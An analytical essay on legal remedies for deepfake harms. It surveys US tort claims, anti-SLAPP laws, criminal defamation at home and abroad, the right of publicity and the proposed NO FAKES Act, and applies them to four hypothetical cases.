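A defendant is liable for false light if they publicise a false portrayal of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and they know it is false or recklessly ignore the risk that it is. The claim doesn't require damage to reputation, so it can cover a fake that flatters its target. *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms* (Peng and Lee, 2025) cites *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc.*, a New York privacy case that the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn won over a children's biography crediting him with invented military honours. A fake of a private person tearfully praising a politician might also qualify. But false light requires viewers to take the content as fact, and several states, including Texas and Florida, have refused to recognise it, partly because it overlaps heavily with defamation.

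A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress does not require a falsehood. The claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally or recklessly caused severe distress by extreme and outrageous conduct. Peng and Lee say that courts often also look for a prior relationship with the victim or knowledge that the victim was vulnerable, which strangers online rarely have.

The Supreme Court narrowed claims for emotional distress in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother in an outhouse, with small print calling it a parody. A jury found that no reasonable reader would believe it and rejected the libel claim, but awarded damages for distress anyway. The Court unanimously reversed. It held that public figures and officials can't recover for distress caused by such a publication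 unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. It reasoned that an "outrageousness" standard would let jurors punish speakers whose views or taste they disliked, and that political cartoonists have long tried to wound their subjects. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court similarly protected a church that had picketed near a Marine's funeral with signs about public issues.

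*Hustler v. Falwell* does not protect a fake that its maker wants people to believe, because such a fake contains the false statement of fact that the parody of Falwell lacked. The case also concerned a public figure, which leaves room for claims by private people over private matters. But *Hustler* appears to bar a celebrity's claim over a sexual forgery openly labelled as AI, because the label removes the false statement of fact, even though the image injures the celebrity whether or not anyone believes it. Courts could distinguish a parody that makes a point from an image that makes none, but *Hustler* gives them no clear test for doing so.

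A 2025 trial shows how these claims can work together. The rapper Megan Thee Stallion sued the blogger Milagro Cooper, who had accused her of perjury and, according to the complaint reported by the ABA Journal, urged followers to watch a deepfake pornographic video of her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Megan Thee Stallion Wins $75K in Defamation/Emotional Distress/Altered Sexual Depiction Case* (2025) reproduces the verdict. Jurors awarded $16,000 for defamation over the perjury accusations, $9,000 for emotional distress, and $50,000 under a separate claim for promoting an altered sexual depiction. The judge had let the distress claim proceed because Cooper had allegedly exploited trauma she knew about, and because her campaign of attacks looked outrageous as a whole. A claimant with only one image from a stranger would have had a weaker case.

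### Damages and injunctions

Defamation damages compensate for lost income, lost standing, humiliation and distress. The common law also allowed presumed damages, which a jury could award without evidence of loss, because people rarely learn who stopped trusting them. *Gertz* barred presumed and punitive damages unless the claimant proves actual malice, though a later decision relaxed this for speech on purely private matters. This limit does not protect the maker of an unlabelled fake, since the claimant can prove the maker knew it was false. Someone who carelessly reshares the fake, if liable at all, usually owes only for losses the claimant can prove.

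Awards vary widely. *W.Va. natives help secure $9.25M verdict against NY Times* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a federal jury in Alabama awarded a former college basketball player $9.25 million against The New York Times in August 2026. BET's *Megan Thee Stallion Wins Defamation Verdict Over Deepfake* reported that Pete's $75,000 award fell to $59,000 because jurors treated Cooper as a media defendant who should have received notice before the suit. But Law Commentary's *Megan Thee Stallion Wins Defamation Case Against Blogger in Miami Federal Court* reported that Cooper would also owe Pete's legal fees, expected to exceed $1 million. Few private victims could spend that much, and a lawyer paid from the winnings has no financial reason to take a case against a defendant with no money.

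Victims usually want the fake removed more than they want damages. American judges nearly always refuse to order removal before trial, because silencing a speaker not yet found liable is a prior restraint, which courts treat with particular suspicion under the First Amendment. Such an order might also suppress a genuine recording that its subject calls fake. Some courts will forbid a defendant to repeat specific statements once a judge or jury has found them defamatory. In case A, that order would come years after the clip had spread, and it would not remove the thousands of copies held by other people.

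### SLAPPs and the cost of defence

The same law can also be used against satirists. A SLAPP is a suit meant to silence a critic through the cost of defending it, whatever its merits. Claims Journal (2026) reported that critics of Trump's multibillion-dollar claims against The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and the BBC have accused him of trying to do this. Most anti-SLAPP laws test the strength of the claim rather than the motive behind it, because motive is hard to prove and a powerful claimant may have a sound case.

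Most American states now have such a law. Typically, the defendant files an early motion showing that the suit arises from speech on a public issue. The two sides then stop exchanging documents and questioning witnesses, and the claimant must produce enough evidence to show the claim could succeed. If the claimant can't, the judge dismisses the suit and usually orders the claimant to pay the defendant's legal fees.

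In January 2024 a New York judge ordered Trump to pay about $393,000 in legal fees to The New York Times and three of its reporters after dismissing his suit over their reporting on his taxes. The case never reached trial. A satirist's defence would normally be simpler and cheaper, but few satirists could advance even a tenth of that sum. A law that repays fees afterwards therefore helps most of them only if they can find a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

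Suits can last for years even where the law provides for early dismissal. Wynn sued the Associated Press in 2018 over a report of a sexual-assault allegation, and the case lasted until 2025 despite Nevada's strong anti-SLAPP law. Some federal appeals courts refuse to apply state anti-SLAPP procedures, so a claimant who can sue in federal court may avoid them. The European Union's 2024 directive requires member states to let judges dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, but only in cases with a cross-border element.

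These laws can also hurt genuine victims. Techdirt's *Steve Wynn Asks Supreme Court To Gut Key First Amendment Standard* (2025), which is hostile to Wynn, quotes his complaint that public figures must prove actual malice with little or no discovery, but evidence of what a defendant knew is usually in the defendant's own files. The problem is smaller with a fake, because the target can swear they never said the words and a forensic expert can examine the file. A claimant may still need the defendant's phone to prove who made the fake, so judges need the power to allow limited discovery on that point.

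### The four cases

In case A the target has a very strong defamation claim against the maker but doesn't know who the maker is. Suing an unnamed "John Doe" lets a lawyer start looking, but the search costs money, and the maker, if found, may be unable to pay damages. The people the target can find are resharers who believed the clip, and most of them have a defence.

The law treats case B sensibly. The parodist made no factual claim, because the label was there when the parodist published. The candidate, as a public figure, can't win against a resharer who believed the video was real. Someone who cropped out the label to deceive people has knowingly published a falsehood and can't rely on the parodist's disclaimer. The parodist's remaining risk is the cost of being sued by mistake or out of spite.

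A libel suit could deter most in Case C, because the committee is identifiable, has money, and knew the image was fabricated. The official must still show that viewers would take the image as fact and that it was damaging. A fabricated picture of a governor taking a bribe would meet this test, but one of the governor signing a bill that the governor really signed would not. No verdict would come before the election, however, and a committee that values winning more than the eventual damages may publish anyway.

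In case D, the victim's options depend on whether her classmates believe the image is real. If they do, she can sue for defamation. If they all know that an app made it, defamation and false light both fail, and she has to rely on emotional distress. That claim is stronger for her than for most victims, because the defendant is a classmate who knows her and can hardly claim not to have foreseen the harm. Even if she wins, she may not be able to collect much from a teenager.

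### Whether courts should loosen the rules

Peng and Lee argue that these claims are poorly suited to deepfakes. Tort law assumes an identifiable wrongdoer and an injury traceable to one act, but a deepfake may come from an anonymous account and spread through recommendation systems across several countries. Each claim also has its own requirement, such as falsity, outrageousness or commercial use, and a victim may be unable to meet any of them.

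Peng and Lee compare the United States with two Asian systems. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects a person's likeness and voice directly. Claimants need not prove that the content was false or show what the defendant intended, and the Beijing Internet Court has upheld a voice actor's claim over an unauthorised AI copy. Singapore has no general right to privacy or publicity, but victims of harassment can seek protection orders and damages for distress, and officials can order corrections and removals. In late 2025, its parliament enacted new rights to sue over online harms, which Peng and Lee had described as a proposal.

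They don't recommend copying either country. China's code does not separate fictional simulation from targeted impersonation, and they warn that its platforms may remove lawful speech to avoid trouble. For the United States, they propose a federal statute on deepfakes and, for especially harmful kinds, a presumption of harm or intent that the defendant would have to disprove. They also propose that courts ease requirements such as actual malice.

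Like overturning *Sullivan*, the last proposal would add almost nothing to the expected penalty in case A and would mainly expose honest resharers and satirists to liability. A presumption of intent would have the same effect, because parodists who sign their work would have to rebut it, while impersonators who are never found would not. On matters of public concern, the presumption might also be unconstitutional. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to make a newspaper prove that what it had printed was true.

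China's experience also suggests that generous rules alone don't lead many people to sue. Peng and Lee report that civil suits over deepfakes remain relatively rare there, which they attribute to the system's reliance on regulators and platforms. Their criticism of requiring a false statement of fact is strongest for sexual forgeries, where the requirement protects very little valuable speech. A presumption of harm limited to those images would help the victim in case D without burdening non-sexual political satire.

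## Criminal defamation and its record of overreach

Many countries and some American states treat defamation as a crime as well as a ground for a lawsuit, so a defamed person who can't find the liar, or can't collect from them, may still be able to go to the police. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks a fine or jail instead of damages. New Hampshire has a typical modern statute, quoted in the federal appeals ruling *Frese v. Formella* (1st Cir. 2022). It makes it a crime to purposely communicate information that the speaker knows is false and knows will tend to expose a living person to "public hatred, contempt or ridicule".

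### What prosecution adds

A prosecution would avoid several obstacles that the target in case A would face in a civil suit. Detectives can get subpoenas and search warrants without anyone filing a lawsuit, and the public pays for the investigation. The threat of jail also matters to a maker who has no money to pay damages.

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that states need criminal libel laws because damages alone would not work against poor libellers. He still thinks these laws should apply to rich and poor alike.

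An older Wisconsin case closely resembles the Pikesville case, but didn't involve AI. Laura Lee Janzig emailed members of a school district to say that a local teacher was having sex with students and videotaping it. The teacher went on administrative leave while police investigated. Investigators traced the email to Janzig, who was dating the teacher's former boyfriend, so the teacher did not have to hire a lawyer or guess who had sent it. Janzig pleaded guilty to criminal defamation and faced up to nine months in jail or a $10,000 fine, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Wisconsin woman convicted of criminal libel*.

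### Garrison and Ashton

English common law made libel a crime because it could start a fight. An insulted man might challenge the writer to a duel whether or not the insult was true, so truth was no defence. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of that law could survive.

Jim Garrison, the district attorney of New Orleans, told a press conference that eight local judges were lazy, took too much holiday and had blocked money for undercover vice investigations. He said this raised questions about "racketeer influences" on them. A judge from another parish, sitting without a jury, convicted him under a statute that carried up to a year in prison and punished even true statements if the speaker acted out of ill will. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish criticism of officials' public conduct only if the speaker showed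 actual malice, the same standard as in civil cases. Hatred of the target does not prove actual malice.

A prosecutor in a case about a fake would also cite Justice William Brennan's opinion. Brennan wrote that "calculated falsehood" has no constitutional protection, because using a known lie as a political tool is at odds with democratic government. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas agreed with the result but would have abolished the crime for criticism of officials, because they suspected that jurors would find malice easy to infer. In a footnote, the Court left open what the Constitution requires for purely private libels, such as the one in case A. A statute that requires a knowing lie would almost certainly satisfy any standard the Court chose.

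Brennan also quoted the Model Penal Code's drafters, who had left this kind of libel out of their template for state criminal laws. They reasoned that criminal law is mostly for conduct that badly shakes a community's sense of security, and that personal slander in America doesn't do that. The Pikesville recording did, at least among the school's staff, so the drafters' objection has less force against a convincing fake than against ordinary gossip.

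Kentucky had no statute defining criminal libel in 1963, when an activist named Ashton went to the town of Hazard during a labour dispute to appeal for food and clothing for unemployed miners. Ashton printed a pamphlet attacking the police chief, among others, and was sentenced to six months in prison and a $3,000 fine. The trial judge had told jurors that criminal libel meant any writing calculated to disturb the peace, corrupt public morals or lead to a crime, and the state's appeal court upheld the conviction under a different definition. In *Ashton v. Kentucky* (1966), the Supreme Court reversed because the crime was too vague. The Institute for Free Speech's *Seventeen states still criminalize criticism of public officials* describes the ruling as effectively ending common-law criminal libel, which left only offences defined by statute.

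State courts have since struck down several of those statutes. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press lists Alabama in 2001 and Utah in 2002, and a federal court struck down Puerto Rico's in 2003. The Minnesota Court of Appeals struck down that state's statute in 2015 in a case about impersonation. Timothy Turner had posted sexual advertisements on Craigslist in the names of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter, and strangers began sending them explicit messages. The court called his conduct reprehensible but reversed his conviction because the statute was so broad that it could also punish people for telling the truth.

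The ABA Journal's *1st Circuit upholds law making it a crime to ridicule people* lists thirteen states with surviving criminal defamation statutes, while the Institute for Free Speech counts seventeen. The list of thirteen includes Minnesota and also Louisiana, whose law the Court found invalid in *Garrison* as applied to critics of officials. Legislatures often leave such laws in the code after a court limits them, and a police officer who consults it may not know about the ruling.

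### The arrest of Robert Frese

Police in New Hampshire twice charged Robert Frese with criminal defamation. In 2012, he wrote on Craigslist that a local life coach ran a scam and distributed heroin. He pleaded guilty without a lawyer, and the court fined him $1,488 but suspended all except $372. In 2018, he commented under a pseudonym on an online newspaper article about a retiring Exeter police officer. He called the man the dirtiest and most corrupt officer he had ever known and said the officer's daughter was a prostitute. The officer's department arrested Frese.

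After a public outcry, the state's attorney general concluded that the police lacked probable cause, because they had no evidence that Frese knew his statements were false. The police dropped the charge. Frese then sued to strike down the statute, saying that he feared another arrest.

The First Circuit upheld the law. Frese conceded that *Garrison* defeated his claim that all criminal defamation laws are unconstitutional. He asked the judges to reconsider that precedent, but only the Supreme Court can overturn it. He also argued that the statute was too vague. The court answered that the statute punishes only knowing falsehoods and uses a definition of defamation that New Hampshire judges and juries have applied for more than a century. In the court's view, the 2018 arrest was wrongful because the police ignored a clear requirement, and a clearer statute would not have prevented it.

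In New Hampshire, police departments can begin criminal defamation prosecutions without consulting a prosecutor. The maximum fine is $1,200 and jail is not a possible sentence, so defendants have no right to a jury or a court-appointed lawyer. In *Frese v. Formella*, the ACLU asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the common law of defamation is too vague to define a crime, particularly where police can prosecute without a lawyer's involvement. The Court refused to hear the case in 2023.

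A law like this does little to deter impersonators. If an impersonator has a 2% chance of being caught, a $1,200 fine amounts to an expected penalty of $24, compared with $100 for the $5,000 award in the earlier example. But an innocent critic faces arrest and a record that may show up on a background check.

Judge Rogeriee Thompson agreed that precedent required the result in *Frese* but wrote separately to argue against criminal defamation laws. She rejected the argument that they are needed because some defendants can't pay damages, since it invites the prosecution of poorer people and assumes that money is the best remedy for defamation. She also pointed out that prosecutors never have to show that a civil suit would have been inadequate. Legislators could easily add that requirement, which would exclude many disputes but not case A.

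### How often prosecutors overreach

American figures don't fully support the common belief that criminal libel is used mainly by officials. In *Rethinking Criminal Libel* (2009), media-law scholar David Pritchard studied prosecutions in Wisconsin from 1991 to 2007. The Nation's *Arresting Criticism* gives his total as 61, fewer than four a year. According to Volokh, 30% of them, or about 18, concerned public matters or officials. Pritchard concluded that prosecution may be a legitimate response to attacks on private people that have nothing to do with public issues.

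The Nation, which opposes criminal defamation laws, reports 121 prosecutions and 26 convictions in Minnesota between 2006 and 2014, and at least 300 convictions in Virginia between 1993 and 2008. A Star Tribune columnist who searched Minnesota's electronic court records found that none of the defendants seemed to be "speaking truth to power". Even so, only about one in five Minnesota prosecutions led to a conviction. Some of the other defendants may have pleaded guilty to different charges, but many probably went through a criminal case without being convicted of anything. In *Criminal Libel Conviction Over Fake-Name Online Reviews*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh estimates that there are 20 to 30 prosecutions a year nationwide. The Virginia and Minnesota totals suggest that the number was once higher.

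Criminal defamation is also rarely discussed in Canada, where the journalism professor Lisa Taylor worked with Pritchard to count convictions. Kappler (2016) reports that convictions rose from an average of 18 a year in 2005–2008 to 37.7 a year in 2009–2012, and that Taylor saw the law being used against critics of police, judges and powerful institutions.

Abuse is easier to find in countries with weaker protection for speech. In Bangladesh, the journalist Morol wrote on Facebook that a goat given away by a state minister in the morning had died that evening, which news organisations had also reported. *Criminal Defamation* (2020) recounts that another journalist, who supported the ruling party, filed a criminal complaint claiming that Morol meant to demean the minister. In May 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists called on a Thai politician, Suchart Chomklin, to drop a criminal defamation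 case against the editor Kowit Phothisan, who faces prison for sharing a Facebook post.

UNESCO's *World Trends in Freedom of Expression and Media Development* (2025) reports that 160 member states still had criminal defamation laws, repeating a count UNESCO first published several years earlier. Foreign Press' *A New UNESCO Brief Outlines How Nations "Misuse" Their Judicial Systems* breaks the count down by region, with 39 of 47 states in Africa, 38 of 44 in Asia and the Pacific, and 29 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The proportion is higher in Western Europe and North America (20 of 25) than in Central and Eastern Europe (15 of 25). The count is therefore a poor guide to how freely people can criticise their governments, since it includes laws that prosecutors ignore as well as those they use every week.

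### The conviction of Maria Ressa

In May 2012 Rappler, a Philippine news site run by the journalist Maria Ressa, published an article linking the businessman Wilfredo Keng to human trafficking and drug smuggling. The country's cybercrime law, which raised the penalty for online libel, was not enacted until that September. Prosecutors applied it anyway, arguing that Rappler had published the article anew in February 2014 by correcting a misspelt word. In June 2020 a Manila court convicted Ressa and the reporter, Reynaldo Santos Jr., and gave each a sentence of six months and a day to six years. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2022 and added more than eight months to the maximum sentence.

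Philippine law presumes malice from a defamatory statement unless the defendant can show a good motive. The trial court applied that presumption because it regarded Keng as a private person, so it did not need to find that Ressa knew the article was false. Peng and Lee's proposal to presume intent in the worst deepfake cases is much narrower, but Ressa's conviction is a reason for caution about such presumptions, especially in criminal law.

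In General Comment 34 (2011), the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, asks states to allow defences of truth and public interest in defamation cases and to avoid punishing mistaken statements about public figures made without malice. It also asks them to consider decriminalising defamation altogether. If they keep the crime, the Committee says, they should use it only in the most serious cases, and prison is "never an appropriate penalty". The Committee also objects to charging a speaker and then delaying the trial, because an unresolved charge can silence someone without a conviction. Soon after adopting the comment, it found that the Philippines had violated the Covenant by imprisoning a radio broadcaster, Alexander Adonis, for libel.

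General comments guide the interpretation of the Covenant but don't bind courts as a treaty does. Still, the Committee's position weakens the best argument for criminal defamation in case A. The Committee might well regard a fake that drives a private person from their home as one of the most serious cases, but its rule would limit a judge to fines, community service and similar penalties. An offender without money would have less reason to fear a fine, though a conviction would still bring the public censure that Nagin emphasises.

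### Countries that kept the crime and one that dropped it

In *Subramanian Swamy v. Union of India* (2016), India's Supreme Court upheld the country's criminal defamation law, which carries up to two years in prison. It reasoned that reputation is part of the constitutional right to life and that free speech must be balanced against it. Truth is a defence only if publishing it serves the public good. The Court was partly reassured that the injured person must complain to a magistrate and that police can't open an investigation into defamation alone. That safeguard removes the main advantage of prosecution in case A, because a victim who doesn't know who made the fake needs police to investigate.

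The procedure has not prevented political use of the law. In 2023 a court in Gujarat gave the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi the maximum sentence of two years for a campaign joke about the surname Modi. He lost his seat in parliament as a result, until the Supreme Court suspended the conviction. India kept the offence when it replaced its colonial-era penal code in 2024, and added community service as a possible penalty. In September 2025 a Supreme Court judge, M. M. Sundresh, remarked during a case against the news site The Wire that the time had come to decriminalise defamation.

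South Korean law punishes damaging statements even when they are true. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for a true statement and five for a false one, rising to three and seven years for statements posted online with intent to defame. A true statement made solely in the public interest is exempt, but the speaker may have to go through an investigation to establish that. In 2021, the Constitutional Court voted five to four to uphold the punishment of true statements. In November 2025, President Lee Jae Myung asked the justice ministry to review whether to abolish it. Punishing true statements does nothing to deter synthetic impersonation, where the recording is always false, and it threatens people who publicly describe real mistreatment by an employer or partner.

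The UK Parliament, by contrast, abolished criminal libel in England, Wales and Northern Ireland through the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, with effect from January 2010. British prosecutors had rarely used the offence, but ministers noted that other governments were citing it to justify laws they used against dissidents. Since 2024, however, it has been an offence to send a message that the sender knows to be false, intending it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. That offence could cover someone who sends a fake recording to frighten its target, but would not clearly cover someone who only wants to get the target sacked.

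### Is a fake a cleaner target?

Most of the abuses above began with a dispute about whether a statement was false or whether the speaker believed it. Frese may have believed that the officer was corrupt. The maker of the recording in case A can't believe that the target spoke those words, so a prosecutor who proves who made it has nearly proved the required knowledge too. A crime limited to fabricated recordings would also not cover accusations made in a speaker's own words, such as Morol's post about the goat or Rappler's article.

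However, police may be wrong about whether a recording is fake. In March 2021 prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of using deepfake technology to make a video that showed a girl on her daughter's cheerleading team vaping. Reporters and forensic experts doubted it, and within two months prosecutors conceded that they could not prove the video was fake. A jury later convicted Spone of harassment over anonymous messages, but by then people around the world had heard her described as a deepfake maker. An official caught on a genuine recording could exploit the same confusion by calling it fake and asking the police to find whoever leaked it.

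A court may also have to decide whether viewers would take an image as fact. In April 2025 a German court gave David Bendels, the editor of a right-wing news site, a seven-month suspended sentence for posting an altered photograph of Nancy Faeser, then the interior minister, holding a sign that read, in German, "I hate freedom of opinion". Bendels called it satire and appealed. The image was undoubtedly a knowing fabrication, but whether he had committed a crime was as hard to decide as in any ordinary libel case.

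Even a precise law lets officials choose whom to charge. In September 2025 the Bihar branch of India's opposition Congress party posted an AI-made video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's dead mother appears to him in a dream and scolds him over his politics. After a member of Modi's party complained, police in Delhi opened a case for offenses including forgery and defamation. Few viewers could have mistaken the dream for real footage. Opposition parties in India are not the only ones to publish such videos, and a police force that answers to the national government has little reason to investigate them all equally.

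A knowledge requirement helps at trial, but it did not prevent Frese's arrest under a statute that already had one. Legislators who want the benefits in case A would do better to limit who can start a prosecution, for example by requiring an independent prosecutor's approval and excluding complaints by officials about their public conduct. With those limits and a requirement that the recording be fabricated, the offence would look less like criminal defamation and more like the newer impersonation crimes.

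### The four cases

Criminal defamation is strongest in case A. A Wisconsin prosecutor could have charged the maker of the Pikesville recording with an offence that fitted the conduct and carried up to nine months in jail, against six for the school charge that Maryland's prosecutors used. Listeners who shared the clip because they believed it would not be guilty under a statute that requires knowledge that the clip is fake. The outcome still depends on whether police will spend months on a misdemeanour, and even then they may not identify the maker.

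The parodist in case B faces more legal risk than the law's defenders suppose. Read literally, New Hampshire's statute covers anyone who knows the words in the video are invented and means to expose the candidate to ridicule, as almost every parodist does. A court would throw out the charge, because the common-law test is how people of reasonable understanding would interpret the video. But a police officer can bring the charge without consulting a lawyer, and a parodist who can't afford one may plead guilty, as Frese did in 2012. The person who cropped out the label to deceive voters, however, is a proper defendant under the same statute.

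In case C the official already has an effective civil claim against a committee with money, so prosecution adds little except the power to arrest the committee's staff before an election. Voters would reasonably suspect the local prosecutor's motive, whichever party the prosecutor belongs to. *Garrison* would permit the charge if the image made a knowingly false statement of fact, but criminal libel has its worst record in this setting.

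In case D, the offence applies only if the image conveys something false that others might believe. If everyone at school knows an app made it, a prosecutor has the same problem as the victim's civil lawyer, however cruel the image is. A juvenile court could at least order supervision or counselling for a teenager who has no money for damages. Legislators have usually dealt with sexual forgeries through separate crimes that don't require anyone to believe the image is real.

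## The right of publicity and the proposed right over digital replicas

The right of publicity gives people control over the use of their own name, face and voice. A claimant can win even if nobody was fooled, whereas defamation, civil or criminal, requires a falsehood that somebody might believe. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would extend this control to realistic AI copies of any person. The existing right rarely helps the victim of a character attack, because it developed around advertising and merchandise, and faking a recording to get a colleague sacked involves neither.

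### From privacy to property

In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, published *The Right to Privacy* in the Harvard Law Review. They were worried about instant photography and gossip columns, and argued that people should be able to sue over unwanted publicity about their private lives even when it was true, because the injury was to their feelings and had little to do with reputation or money.

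In 1902, New York's highest court held that Abigail Roberson had no claim against a flour company that had printed thousands of posters with her portrait without asking her. The next year, after a public outcry, the state legislature made it unlawful to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

The right became something people could sell after *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Haelan had bought the exclusive right to use certain baseball players' photographs to sell gum. Its rival Topps then signed some of the same players. Topps argued that a player could only waive his privacy, so Haelan had a promise not to be sued but nothing it could enforce against a competitor. Judge Jerome Frank answered that players also had a "right of publicity", which they could license exclusively. He observed that famous people are seldom hurt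 by seeing their pictures in advertisements but would feel "sorely deprived" if nobody paid them.

The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled on the right of publicity only once. Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball at an Ohio fair, and a television station filmed his whole act of about fifteen seconds and showed it on the news. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), five justices held that the First Amendment did not protect the station. They compared the right to copyright, because people who could watch the entire act at home had less reason to pay to see it. That reasoning helps a singer whose cloned voice competes with her own records much more than it helps an impersonated school principal, who was not trying to sell a performance.

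### The commercial-use requirement

Most states recognise some form of the right of publicity, usually limited to advertising and merchandise. California's main statute covers the knowing use of someone's name, voice, photograph or likeness on products or in selling, and sets minimum damages of $750. Judge-made law can go further. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which a former backing singer imitated her voice, so imitating a voice could be unlawful long before cloning software existed. But Ford used the imitation to sell cars, while the maker of the fake in case A and the classmate in case D have no product to sell.

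Some states' judge-made versions of the right of publicity require only that the defendant used the person's identity for the defendant's own advantage. The law professor Jennifer Rothman, a leading authority on the right, told Popp in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* that Pennsylvania's common law might cover students who make mocking AI videos of their teachers, because the advantage need not be commercial and could be "cred" or followers online. An anonymous impersonator seeking revenge gains neither, though a court might count the revenge itself as an advantage.

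Rothman also said that celebrities sue because they can recover enough to pay a lawyer. Many of these laws set no minimum award, and the awards that others set may be too small to make a private person's case worth bringing.

### How courts protect expressive works

A use of someone's likeness may be art or comment even if it makes money. California's Supreme Court devised the best-known test for such cases in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, sold T-shirts printed with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether the likeness was raw material for something new or the substance of what he was selling. Saderup's drawing was skilful but literal, so he lost. Two years later DC Comics won under the same test because it had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains called the Autumn brothers.

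This transformative-use test is awkward for AI satire because a faithful clone copies a person's likeness literally, leaving only the words and the situation to be new. In *Hilton v. Hallmark Cards* (2010), Paris Hilton sued over a greeting card that put her face on a cartoon waitress and used her catchphrase, "that's hot". A federal appeals court refused to end the case early because the joke resembled an episode of her television show too closely for judges to call it transformative as a matter of law. A satirist who makes a photorealistic clone of a candidate may also fail to get a case dismissed early, since the clone is a more literal likeness than the cartoon.

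The same court gave speakers more protection in *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016). Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb-disposal expert, said the film *The Hurt Locker* was based on his life. The court held that letting him sue would restrict the film because of its content, and that California could not justify that restriction under strict scrutiny. It distinguished *Zacchini* because the film-makers had not taken a performance from which Sarver made his living. A legislature that drops the commercial-use requirement would therefore begin to regulate the speech that the First Amendment protects most strongly.

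### Tennessee, California and New York

Tennessee made that move first with its ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act), which has been in force since July 2024 and protects a person's voice, including a simulation of it. Anyone who makes another person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can be liable even if they are not advertising anything. On its face, the Act covers the Pikesville recording. It exempts news, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them, so the exemption gives satirists little protection beyond what the Constitution already provides.

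California and New York have focused on performers. One California law, in force since 2025, makes some contract terms unenforceable if they let a producer replace a performer with a digital replica without a reasonably specific description of its uses. Another lets the heirs of dead celebrities sue for at least $10,000 over replicas in films and recordings. New York's 2020 statute on dead performers, as first enacted, let a producer avoid liability by putting a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits. None of these laws would help a living person who isn't a performer, such as a schoolteacher, though New York's older privacy statute may still cover commercial cloning. Rothman told Popp that two voice actors had won the opening round of a suit under New York law over clones of their voices.

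### Denmark and India

The Danish government proposed in 2025 to put a similar protection into copyright law. Under its draft, anyone could object when others share a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, and protection would last for fifty years after death. Parody, satire and social criticism would be exempt, unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. The government planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. The draft covers private people whose likeness has no commercial value. Its exemption for satire depends partly on deception and danger, which is close to the distinction between the parodist and the cropper in case B.

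India has no statute on the subject, so its High Courts have drawn on privacy, trademark and copyright law to develop what they call personality rights. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred named defendants and unknown others from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including through AI. It also ordered officials to have links blocked. Courts can issue such orders at the first hearing, before the defendants respond, and the material can be blocked without anyone identifying who made it.

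This partly solves the problem of the anonymous offender, but it relies on judges silencing people without hearing from them. An American court would almost certainly see that as a prior restraint. Indian judges have noticed the danger too, and in 2024 the Delhi court declined to order the immediate removal of a YouTube creator's humorous video about the actor Jackie Shroff because it wanted to hear from the creator first. The claimants in these cases have mostly been film stars and singers, who can afford a High Court suit.

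### What the NO FAKES Act would cover

In April 2023 a song called "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI vocals that sounded like Drake and the Weeknd, spread on streaming services. Recording-industry lobbyists took the matter to Congress. The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced on 20 May 2026 was the fourth to surface in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee then rewrote parts of it. The account below uses the text the committee reported on 24 June, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

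The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The definition covers only recordings or images in which the person did not perform or appear, or in which someone materially altered the "fundamental character" of their performance or appearance. It excludes cartoons, which aren't realistic, and impressionists, whose voices aren't computer-generated.

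Every individual would hold the proposed right over digital replicas, whether or not their identity has commercial value. It would be a form of property that a living person could license but not sell. A licence could last up to ten years, and would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity. After death the right would pass to heirs for ten years, and they could renew it in five-year periods while the person's voice or likeness remained in authorised public use, up to seventy years after the death. Record companies with exclusive contracts could sue on behalf of their artists.

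Ordinary defendants are liable if they make a replica available to the public when they know, or deliberately avoid learning, that it is a replica and that its use is unauthorised. Someone who shares a fake because they believe it has a defence, and someone who learns the truth later can escape liability by removing it as soon as feasible. The knowledge requirement doesn't protect parodists, because they know that the replica is fake and unauthorised. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived or harmed, or that the defendant meant any harm.

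The bill protects lawful speech largely through its exclusions. A genuine news, public affairs or sports report may use a replica that is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it. Documentaries and historical or biographical works may use one, even with some fictionalisation, unless it creates the false impression that the person really took part. The bill also excludes fleeting or negligible uses, as well as "bona fide" satire, parody, criticism, commentary and scholarship if the use is "consistent with the public interest". None of these exclusions applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct.

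Telling viewers that a replica is unauthorised or made by AI is no defence to liability. This rule makes sense for a right based on consent, since a cloned song can take sales from the real singer even when it is labelled, and for sexual forgeries, where a label does not undo the injury. It makes less sense for political parody, where a label is the parodist's main way to avoid deceiving people. A court could still treat a label as evidence that a work is bona fide parody, but the text leaves judges to work out how this rule fits with the protection for parody.

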